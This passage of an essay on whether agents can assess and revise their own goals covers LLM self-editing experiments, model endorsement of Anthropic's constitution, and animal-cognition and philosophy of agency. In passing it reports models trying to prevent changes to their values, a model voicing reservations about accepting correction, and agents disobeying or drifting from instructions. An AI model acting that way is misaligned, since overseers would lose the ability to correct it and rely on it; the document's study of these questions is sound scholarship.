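| Model | Comparisons | New instructions better | Old instructions better | No reliable difference |
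|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote its self-description without detectably changing its answers, and GPT-5.1's edits made its answers worse more often than better. The samples are small, and two answers judged equally good might still reflect different behaviour. But the result limits Tallam's claim that a new self-description takes effect at once. It did so when the new text gave a definite instruction, such as to answer quickly, but apparently not when it only replaced one flattering adjective with another.

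The wording of the models' stated values changed more than the values themselves. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model, generally from the first version onwards. When Stroganov asked the models about their values without any self-editing, each model's answers were closer to what it had written for itself than to what other models had written. These agents seem mostly to have written down values that training had already given them, so even the freest runs are weak evidence of an agent choosing what to value.

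Other agents have edited their profiles under pressure. In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran 25 characters, all played by Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated world where they died if they ran out of water. Each character had a fixed original profile, ranging from deeply helpful to ruthless, and a current profile that it could revise after enough important events. Across nine runs, the characters added 111 moral limits to their profiles. The largest group, with 27 limits, concerned self-deception. One ruthless character resolved not to "use spiritual language to mask the will to power".

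A self-interested character called Hale revised its profile five times in one run and eventually described itself as capable of self-deception, but it never completed a trade. Ng and colleagues warn that a change in a character's profile does not show that its values or actions have changed. They also cannot say whether the profiles changed because of scarcity, the model's training, or a prompt that showed the original and current profiles side by side and asked whether the character had changed. As they made these reviews harder to trigger, five, then two, then one of the 25 characters revised their profiles, so the number of revisions depended partly on how often the software triggered a review.

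### Asking a model whether it endorses its values

Most of what a model values comes from training, which its developer controls. Anthropic sets out the values it wants its Claude models to have in *Claude's Constitution* (2026). When announcing the document, Anthropic called it the "final authority" on how Claude should behave and said that it is used at several stages of training. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to value safety for its own sake, where safety includes not undermining people's legitimate efforts to correct Claude. Anthropic also hopes that Claude will endorse these values as its own.

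Anthropic has asked its models whether they endorse its constitution, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety, includes a section on their views. According to a web guide also titled *Claude's Constitution*, four models each read the whole constitution 25 times, and each time were asked whether they endorsed it, what they would change and which provision was weakest. Mythos Preview began with "yes" all 25 times. Claude Opus 4.6 also consistently endorsed it, after working through some tensions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed it in 48 per cent of its answers and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 16 per cent. In a later system card, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 generally endorses the constitution but has reservations about the part on accepting correction.

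A model's statement that it endorses its values is weak evidence that it has examined them and found them good. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview to behave in line with the constitution, which says that Claude should ideally endorse it, so successful training would produce that statement even if the model had never examined its values. The same problem applies to Kate, who was skilfully brought up to revere surgery and does so in her calmest moments. Reservations are somewhat more informative because they go against the constitution's main emphasis, but the constitution also invites Claude to disagree, so training could produce reservations too. A model's account of what it values also may not match what it does.

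In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic promises to work with Claude to find things that would change the norms it trains Claude on, to develop ways for Claude to register disagreement, and to seek Claude's feedback on major decisions that might affect it. These promises concern procedure, and neither they nor the endorsement rates show that a model's answer has yet changed how Anthropic trained a later model. If an answer did, the first model's reasoning would help change the later model's goals, but only because people at Anthropic found it persuasive.

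Arike and colleagues note that language models have sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being told to.

### Who carries out the revision

| Case | Who or what makes the change | Part played by the agent's own reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| A person gives up an ambition | The person, often with plans or contracts to help | Can start the change, but controls behaviour only in part |
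| Researchers rewrite an agent's goal | The researchers | None in making the change, but may help the agent to adopt it |
| An agent drifts from its instructions | Its own record, outside pressure and values from training | Ranges from almost none to explicit plans to disobey |
| An agent rewrites its own instructions | The agent, through software that loads the new text | Can cause the edit, which may not alter behaviour |
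| A developer trains a model towards new values | The developer | None, unless the developer acts on what a model says |

A change can still be the agent's own revision if it needs outside help. Kate may need a letter of resignation, a new timetable and a friend who asks how the job search is going. Software that reloads an identity file could help an AI agent in the same way. It matters more whether the change depends on the reason for it. If Kate gave up surgery because she found it dull, and then learned that an undiagnosed illness had made everything dull that year, she would reconsider.

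Researchers could run the same test on an agent that edits its own instructions. They could give it false evidence against one of its goals, let it rewrite the goal, and later reveal that the evidence was false. If it restored the goal and its behaviour followed, its reasoning would have controlled both the revision and its reversal. Tallam's experiment came close, but the experimenter restored the old text by hand. GPT-5 mini's disobedience would also be a good case to test, since the security warnings that apparently persuaded it were fake and nobody told it so.

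## Whether human deliberation differs in kind from animal and machine goal pursuit

Kate's reasoning controls her goal if she would return to surgery after learning that an illness had caused her boredom. Many philosophers think that only humans have this control, and that it makes human agency different in kind from a rat's or a program's. Others think the difference is one of degree.

### Degree and kind

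Darwin claimed in *The Descent of Man* that humans differ from other animals in degree, not in kind. As Woodward (2024) explains in *Caretakers of value*, he meant that every human mental capacity evolved gradually and has a precursor in some other animal. Biologists have since found many precursors. Vervet monkeys communicate with calls, crows make tools, and meerkats teach their young. Psychologists have also found that people reason less than they think they do, and often come up with their reasons after acting.

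None of this rules out a difference in kind, since gradual change can produce one, as when cooling water turns into ice. Woodward accepts most of the findings but argues that humans have put inherited capacities to a new use, which gives them the potential to understand what is valuable and respond to it because it is valuable.

A poker player deciding whether to call a large bet may think about her opponent's smile, his earlier play and how close she is to winning money. In *Rational Agency*, Marcus points out that even if no other animal can do this, human agency might still not be distinctive. A sceptic can say that the player and a dog act on their thoughts in the same way, and that her thoughts are merely more sophisticated.

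Marcus thinks that a difference in kind would require a distinct way of bringing about change, as distinct as an animal's movement is from a plant's growth. He proposes that when someone acts for a reason, her taking the reason to justify the action *is* the causal connection between the reason and the action. The usual alternative is that a desire and a belief cause the action through some further mechanism, but they can cause it in the wrong way. In Donald Davidson's example, a climber wants to save himself and realises that he could do so by letting go of the rope that holds his companion. The thought so stuns him that he lets go. His desire and belief caused him to let go, but he did not do it for a reason.

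Applied to goals, Marcus's proposal implies that when Kate concludes that she should pursue teaching, her judgement is itself the change in her goal. The sceptic thinks the judgement and the change are separate events, and that the change may not follow. Marcus admits that his idea goes against most thinking about causation, since whether one thing causes another does not normally depend on how anybody regards them.

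### Reason as an extra part or a different whole

Boyle (2012), in *Additive Theories of Rationality*, criticises additive theories, which describe perceiving and desiring without mentioning reasons and then add a separate power to monitor and regulate them. Frankfurt's account is roughly additive, because it starts with the kind of first-order desires that animals also have and adds higher-order desires. Boyle prefers a *transformative* view, on which the ability to reason changes what perceiving and desiring are. Ward, in *Transformative Embodied Cognition*, compares the additive view to chocolate frosting on a plain cupcake and the transformative view to chocolate baked into the cake.

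This is a different dispute from the one about degree and kind. An additive theorist can believe that only humans can monitor their desires, which would be a difference in kind. But she will still say that Kate's wanting to operate is the same sort of state as a dog's wanting a walk.

Boyle raises two problems for the additive view, each modelled on a classic objection to Descartes, who thought that mind and body were separate. The *Interaction Problem* is how reason could affect desires in the right way if they are independent of it. Kate's judgement that surgery is not worth doing might weaken her desire for it, but a sedative might do the same without giving her any reason to want surgery less. If her desire does not respond to reasons, it is hard to see how her judgement could give her a reason to change it.

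The *Unity Problem* is about who has the desires. If one part of Kate oversees an animal's desires, it is unclear why she should say "I want to operate" rather than "it wants to operate", as a rider might say of a horse.

Additive theorists have a fairly good answer to the Interaction Problem. Partly independent systems can share control of behaviour, as habits and goal-directed actions do in Dickinson and Pérez's theory. The experiments on intentions also suggest some independence, because strengthening people's intentions changed their behaviour only about half as much as it changed the intentions themselves. If judging that one should do something were simply a change in what one pursues, we would expect a smaller gap. Marcus lists people who act against their own judgement among the challenges to his account. A transformative theorist can say that a human desire, unlike a dog's, is defective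 when it resists a good reason. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the defect is so common.

The Unity Problem is harder to answer. Frankfurt's unwilling addict can say that the force moving him is not his own, and the additive view seems to put everybody in his position. Moving the same body as Kate's judgements do is not enough to make a desire hers, since the addict's craving also moves the same body as his judgements. An additive theorist could say instead that a desire is more fully Kate's the more it responds to what she thinks. That is plausible, but it gives up some of the independence that made the view additive.

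### Whether the transformative view leaves animals with any desires

The most direct objection to the transformative view is that it makes animals too unlike us. *Transformative Theories of Rationality*, a talk at Washington University in St Louis, argues that these theories confuse using perception to gain knowledge with reflecting on what one perceives. According to the talk, once we separate the two, animals either perceive in exactly the sense that we do, or they don't perceive at all. Some animals clearly do perceive, so the transformative view must be false. A similar argument applies to desire. If wanting something requires a view about whether it is worth wanting, then a hungry rat does not want food.

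Ward holds that human and animal capacities are two species of one genus. When he and Nelly the dog both leap for a frisbee, they are in a sense doing the same thing, although only his leap draws on abilities connected with giving reasons. This view is coherent, since squares and triangles are both polygons without either being a simpler version of the other. But it still needs an account of what the genus is. Marcus calls the lack of a plausible account of animal thought and action the most significant challenge for his side.

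One candidate for the genus is a state that directs an animal towards an outcome and depends on that outcome's current value. A rat shows such a state in a devaluation experiment, and Kate would too. But an additive theorist would say that this is just what they meant by "desire", and that reasons come in afterwards. The transformative theorist has to show that the shared description leaves out something about Kate's desire itself, not just something about Kate.

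Hegarty (2025), in *Transformative Rationality and the Problem of 'Creeping Rationalism'*, objects that the transformative view of rationality also claims too much about human beings. Some transformative theorists count a capacity as rational if it makes sense to ask "Why?" about some of its exercises, and they hold that natural science cannot completely explain rational capacities. But we can ask someone why she is walking somewhere or holding her breath, so the view implausibly implies that science cannot completely explain walking or breathing. Hegarty considers several ways to limit the view to fewer capacities and argues that they are either circular or inconsistent with its core commitments.

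The objection succeeds against versions that put reason beyond the reach of science. It is weaker against a more modest version, which says that learning to give reasons changes the brain in ordinary ways, and so changes how people want things. But the modest version is partly a prediction about behaviour, so it needs evidence.

### Ends an animal does not assess

Korsgaard accepts that animals act and have ends. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she argues that an animal's instincts determine how it perceives the world, so that prey appears as something to chase and a predator as something to flee. The animal acts on these perceptions without asking, as a person can, whether they give it a reason to act.

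Her argument rests on the premise that an agent can assess an end only if it can think of its own ground for acting *as* a ground. Kate needed this ability to apply the reflective test to her dread of disappointing her family, because she had to identify the dread before she could reject it.

One objection to Korsgaard is that animals sometimes hold back from what attracts them. *Why might animals remember?*, a review of research on animal memory, describes chimpanzees and orangutans that chose a tool they could use later, in another room, to get a reward. In some cases they chose the tool over an immediate reward. Korsgaard can reply that the ape only found one end more attractive than another, and need not have asked whether either was worth having.

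Hegarty (2025), in *Practically Rational Animals*, also challenges the premise. He argues that if some animals invent means to their goals by reasoning, they are probably self-conscious, and he directs this against views that tie rationality to having a *concept* of oneself. This seems promising, since an animal that works out a new way to reach a fruit may need to keep track of what it can do itself. If he is right, some animals could recognise a goal as their own without language or philosophy. Judging the goal would be a further step. Korsgaard's contrast between humans and animals combines these two abilities, and the evidence may support the contrast for only one of them.

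People also often act without deliberating. Marcus answers that rational agency does not require deliberation each time, because a person who acts without pausing can still be exercising the ability she would use if she paused. This reconciles Korsgaard's view with the rarity of deliberation, but it means that the difference between a person and a chimpanzee cannot be observed in most of what they do.

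### Whether thinking about thoughts needs words

José Luis Bermúdez argues in *Thinking without Words* (2003) that animals can think about the world but cannot think about their own thoughts. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. To evaluate a thought, a thinker has to hold it in mind as an object and consider how it relates to other thoughts, for instance whether one follows from another.
2. A thought can be an object in this way only if it has some vehicle that the thinker can consciously attend to.
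3. The vehicle has to display the structure of the thought, or its logical relations will not be apparent.
4. Pictures and mental models do not display this structure, and a language-like code inside the brain, if there is one, is not open to conscious attention.
5. Only sentences of a public language remain.

If assessing a goal requires putting it into words, no animal without language could assess its own goals. Kate can ask whether "helping people understand things is worth doing" follows from what she has noticed about tutoring, because she can put both into words. Such an animal might still have thoughts that guide it well.

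The argument is weak where it claims that thinking about a thought always means examining its logical structure. Robert Lurz objected in 2007 that a creature might think of another's belief as a relation to a situation in the world, without thinking of a sentence or anything like one. Simple desires seem even easier to represent this way. To represent that I want *that fruit*, I may only need to think of myself and the fruit, and have some idea of wanting. Bermúdez himself distinguishes wanting an object from wanting something to be the case, and his argument is much stronger for the second kind of desire.

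Animals can also respond to their own mental states without words. In 2001 Robert Hampton showed rhesus monkeys a picture and, after a delay, usually let them choose between a memory test with a good reward and a smaller, guaranteed reward. Sometimes they had to take the test. They did better on the tests they chose than on those they could not avoid, so something in them tracked whether they remembered. This may have been only a feeling of hesitation, and the experiment tested memory, not goals. But it shows that an animal can use information about its own mind without examining its thoughts.

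Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal reported in 2000 that a man with severe aphasia, who had largely lost the use of grammar, could still work out what other people falsely believed. So adults do not seem to need grammatical sentences each time they think about thoughts. But the man had used language for decades before his illness, so he may have needed it to acquire the ability.

### Steps between reflex and deliberation

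Michael Tomasello's *The Evolution of Agency* (2022) distinguishes four kinds of agent, each with more control over its behaviour than the one before, rather than drawing a single line between humans and animals. In *Agency and Intentionality* (2025), he describes agents in general as feedback control systems that pursue goals, decide how to pursue them in the current situation and monitor the results. This is close to Rosenblueth and colleagues' idea of purpose, except that an agent makes decisions and a torpedo only corrects its course. The table gives one piece of evidence for each kind of agent.

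| Kind of agent | Model for it | New ability | Example of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Lizards | Pursues a goal flexibly and can stop | Lizards learn to remove an unfamiliar cap to reach food |
| Intentional | Squirrels and other mammals | Considers possible actions before choosing | Rats pause at a junction while their brain activity runs ahead down each path |
| Rational | Great apes | Supervises its own decisions | Chimpanzees that did not see where food went look into the tubes before choosing |
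| Socially normative | Humans | Shares goals and holds itself to shared standards | Toddlers try to bring back an adult who stops playing a joint game |

The evidence becomes harder to interpret further down the table. The rats' brain activity is fairly direct evidence that they consider options, because researchers can tell from it which path a rat is representing. A chimpanzee that looks into a tube may know that it does not know where the food is, or it may simply search whenever it can't see any. In Felix Warneken and colleagues' 2006 study of joint games, three young chimpanzees, unlike the children, never tried to bring their partner back, but three animals are too few to support a conclusion about the species.

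Tomasello (2024), in *Agency and Cognitive Development*, finds a similar order in children. He argues that infants are goal-directed agents from birth but at first represent only what is actual. At nine to 12 months, they also begin to imagine possibilities. At three or four years, they start to think about their own thinking and to represent what is objectively true and what people ought to do.

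A child who can represent what people ought to do has a standard for judging goals that is not just another desire. On this account, the standard comes from belonging to a group that does things in a certain way. That would help explain how anyone starts to evaluate a final goal, but it does not show that the group's standard is good. Kate's horror of leaving medical school may also come from belonging to such a group.

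Tomasello's theory has features of both the additive and the transformative views. Each new kind of agent has an extra level of control that supervises the levels below, which sounds additive. But he also thinks that children of different ages live in different worlds, because new forms of agency change what they can represent. If he is right, adding a level of control can transform the whole agent, and Boyle's two options are less opposed than they appear.

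Birds complicate the sequence. Their ancestors separated from ours long before apes existed, yet some of the best experiments on animal planning have used jays and ravens.

### Planning for a want one does not have

According to the *Bischof-Köhler hypothesis*, only humans can act for a future need that differs from what they want at the moment. For example, a person who has just had dinner can shop for breakfast. If the hypothesis is right, a squirrel that buries nuts in autumn is following a fixed pattern or a present urge to bury them.

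To provide for a want it does not feel, an animal would have to represent that want without having it. Evaluating one's own goals requires a similar detachment. For example, someone deciding whether to become a teacher has to consider what she would care about as a teacher before she cares about it.

Caroline Raby and colleagues tested the hypothesis in 2007 with western scrub-jays, which hide food and retrieve it later. *Time in mind* (2026) describes an experiment in which eight birds learned that they would get breakfast after a night in one room but not after a night in another. During this training they received only powdered food, which they could not hide, so they could not learn from experience that storing food in the room without breakfast was useful. One evening, the birds unexpectedly got whole pieces of food. Although they were not hungry, they hid an average of about 16.3 items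 in the room without breakfast and about 5.4 in the other (*t*(7) = 3.01, *p* = 0.02).

*Episodic memory in animals?* (2025) describes another experiment, in which both rooms provided breakfast, peanuts in one and dog kibble in the other. When the jays could store both foods, they put more of each in the room where it would not be served. Having been hungry in a room could not by itself explain this, because neither room had left them hungry.

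Both results have a simpler explanation, which Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021) call *compensatory caching* in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*. A jay might learn to store more of a food wherever that food has been scarce, without thinking about the future. They designed a test in which compensatory caching and planning predicted different patterns, and found neither pattern. The birds spread their food about evenly over the available places. This study used a different species, so it does not refute the earlier results, but it weakens the case that jays generally plan.

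In 2007, Sérgio Correia, Anthony Dickinson and Nicola Clayton set up a sharper conflict between present and future wants. They let scrub-jays eat their fill of one food, then let them store that food and a second one. Shortly before the birds could retrieve their stores, the researchers fed them the second food, so that they would now want the first. The jays at first mostly stored the second food, which they wanted at the time, but on later trials they shifted away from it.

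According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis objected that the jays did not come to *prefer* storing the food that would be more desirable later. The birds only stopped favouring the food they wanted at the time, which does not clearly show that they were providing for a future want. The shift also required experience of the earlier trials, so the birds could have learned which food was rewarding to store.

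In *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays*, Thom and Clayton (2014) looked for another sign of foresight. If the birds anticipate eating their stores, they might store more food where they can get it back sooner. The jays showed no such preference with delays ranging from seven minutes to 49 hours. They may be indifferent to the delay, or they may not represent the delays at all.

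### Ravens with tools and pigeons with two keys

Storing food might be a specialized skill unrelated to general planning, so Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath gave ravens tasks they do not face in the wild. In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017), five ravens learned to open a puzzle box with a particular stone and to exchange a token for food. Later, when the box was out of sight, the experimenters offered them a tray with the right object among several useless ones. The ravens usually picked the right object and used it when the box or the trading partner returned, after delays of up to 17 hours. They could also pass up a small treat to take the tool.

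Critics including Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Suddendorf replied that the tool had already led to food many times in training, so a raven might pick it because it had become attractive, without planning to use it. In 2018 Johan Lind showed with computer simulations that a learner that only passes value back from rewards to earlier events can reproduce much of the ravens' performance. The raven experiment also did not test the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, because the ravens wanted the food both when they chose the tool and when they used it.

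Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green reported an even more human-looking result in *Commitment, Choice and Self-Control* (1972). Their pigeons chose between two seconds' access to grain at once and four seconds' access after a four-second delay. They always took the small immediate reward. The experimenters then added an earlier choice between two keys. One led to the same two options after a wait of *T* seconds, and the other led to only the larger reward after the same wait. When *T* was short, the pigeons chose the first key and then took the small reward, but as *T* grew long, they tended to choose the second key, which removed the temptation.

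This looks like Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. But the pigeon need not foresee any temptation. Suppose a reward of *A* seconds' access after a delay of *D* seconds has the value

*V* = *A*/(1 + *D*).

Psychologists often use formulas of this shape, although the constant here is invented. At the moment of temptation, the small reward is worth 2/(1 + 0) = 2 and the large one is worth 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8, so the pigeon takes the small one. Ten seconds earlier, the small reward is worth 2/11, or about 0.18, and the large one is worth 4/15, or about 0.27. The large reward is ahead whenever

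4/(5 + *T*) > 2/(1 + *T*),

which is true if *T* is more than three seconds. A pigeon that pecks for the higher number will commit itself without representing its later preference. The shape of the curve matters here. If each extra second multiplied a reward's value by the same fraction *δ*, the large reward would be worth 2*δ*⁴ times as much as the small one whatever *T* was, and the pigeon would never switch.

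The same calculation could explain why a person signs a contract to stop smoking when the next cigarette is hours away. So precommitment alone is not evidence of a second-order desire in people either. Better evidence would be that someone can say which later desire she is guarding against, and chooses a different safeguard if she learns that she faces a different danger.

None of these experiments tests whether an animal can judge if a want is worth satisfying. Even if jays plan for tomorrow's hunger, they may take for granted that hunger should be satisfied. They would then be able to represent a want they do not feel, which is part of what deliberation about ends requires.

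### Machines that look ahead

Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that how closely a machine resembles a deliberating person depends partly on how engineers train it. In supervised learning, they compare a system's outputs with the right answers, whereas in reinforcement learning they score what it does. Both methods produce systems that respond selectively to their inputs, but only reinforcement learning is sensitive to the instrumental value of an output, so Butlin counts the systems it produces as agents.

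Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, distinguishes among these agents. All of them meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency, but those that also use a model of their environment to search ahead can reasonably be said to act for reasons. A chess program of this type considers a move, predicts the reply, evaluates the resulting position, and makes the move because of that evaluation. The CoinRun agent has no such model, so it would be only a minimal agent. The Sokoban agent is harder to place because its designers gave it no model, yet it seems to have learned to compare routes before taking them.

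This standard is close to Heyes and Dickinson's belief and desire criteria for rats. Other philosophers ask for more. Butterfill, in *two kinds of purposive action*, holds that someone who acts for reasons cares about being reasonable. Like honesty, this concern shows in how she pursues her goals, such as getting fed or paid, and is not a further goal itself. She need not think about her reasons while acting, but she knows she could explain herself if she had to.

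A chess program's search gives it nothing like this concern, and the program never weighs winning against any other end. Butlin's and Marcus's claims are compatible because Butlin and Marcus mean different things by "acting for a reason". Butlin's weaker sense is still useful because it identifies a real difference between artificial agents, which engineers can check for by looking at how an agent selects its actions.

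Tomasello (2025) suggests in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* that anyone who wants more human-like AI should study how natural agents evolved. Our animal ancestors had a series of distinct designs for making decisions, and humans began to coordinate shared goals through language only at the end. Developers of language-model agents have worked in nearly the opposite order. They first train a network to predict text that people wrote, then use reinforcement learning to improve it at tasks, and finally connect it to software that lets it act.

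The order in which goal pursuit and deliberation develop may matter. A lizard pursues steady goals without evaluating them, and on Tomasello's account, human discussion of goals regulates a much older system that was already pursuing them. A language model can discuss whether a goal is worthwhile and then, like the simulated fund managers, drift from its own goal after reading a few emails. If a model lacks a stable system for pursuing goals, its arguments about them may have little to regulate. But nobody has shown that stable goal pursuit has to come first, and newer models resisted the same emails far better.

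### Agents that argue about their goals

Suppose an AI agent running an investment fund writes a sound argument that it should care less about profit and more about emissions. Bermúdez's argument does not count against this agent, because it has the sentences he thinks animals lack. But he holds only that language is necessary for thinking about one's thoughts, and it may not be sufficient. The agent's sentence "my goal is profit" could be an accurate report or only a likely continuation of the text, and experiments have found that models' self-reports are sometimes accurate and sometimes wrong.

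By Korsgaard's standard, the agent's goal must depend on its endorsement. An agent that would go on maximising profit whatever it concluded has not assessed that goal in her sense, however good an essay it writes about it. An agent that stopped because of its own argument would come closer to meeting the standard, though a follower of Korsgaard would also want to know whether it treats the conclusion as binding or as one more input that happened to redirect it. It is as hard to think of a behavioural test for this in agents as it is in people.

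The additive view is the most encouraging for engineers, because they could take a system that already pursues goals, attach a component that criticises those goals, and give that component enough control. Many current agents nominally have this design. On the transformative view, it would have the problems that Boyle finds in additive accounts of people, since the critic could switch the original system's goals on and off but could not give it reasons. A single network that learned to pursue goals and to argue about them together might escape this objection, because the two abilities could share internal states. The overlap that Atkinson and colleagues measured between a model's choices and its accurate reports is a small example of such sharing, although the models only described preferences and did not criticise them.

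Tomasello's highest kind of agent also needs others to share goals with, and it holds itself to standards they have in common. An AI agent can receive criticism from people and other agents, but it is unclear whether it helps set the standards or only adjusts to them.

### Where evidence could decide

McLear (2022) frames the dispute over addition and transformation as whether rationality is a capacity like others or one that radically changes how all a person's capacities function. Psychologists could test this. On the additive view, people's basic wants should work like an animal's until reasoning changes them. Dickinson behaved much like his rats when he set off for watermelon the morning after he had eaten it and been sick. An experimenter could make a new drink unpleasant for people in the same way, explain the connection to half of them, and measure how hard everyone works for the drink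 before tasting it again. If the explanation alone reduced their effort as much as a taste did, their wanting would be responding directly to a reason. If people sincerely called the drink disgusting and worked for it anyway, the additive view would gain support.

A transformative theorist might accept either result, arguing that the view is about what desires are, not how quickly they change. That position is consistent, but it gives no reason to expect people to be better than animals at changing their goals.

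The most useful animal experiment would make the animal choose between satisfying a present want and a different future one on the first trial, before it could learn which choice is rewarded. The task would also have to be something other than storing food, which jays do readily even without a reward. Success would be stronger evidence against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis than the existing results are. It would not challenge Korsgaard's claim unless the animal also rejected a want that it expected to have, for some reason other than a stronger want. No one has yet proposed a convincing way to detect such a rejection in a creature that cannot talk.

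Researchers can remove a neural network's ability to reason about goals while leaving much of the rest intact, which they cannot do with a person. Anthropic's researchers came close when they suppressed the representations that a model uses in complex reasoning and found that it still wrote fluently. If an agent without these representations pursued the same goals in the same way on easy tasks, its reasoning about them would be a separate addition, like the frosting on Ward's cupcake. If its goals changed, and not just its skill, that reasoning would be part of how it pursues goals, like chocolate in the cake. Researchers would need control tasks of equal difficulty in which the goal is not in question, because a damaged network may fail to reach a goal it is still pursuing.
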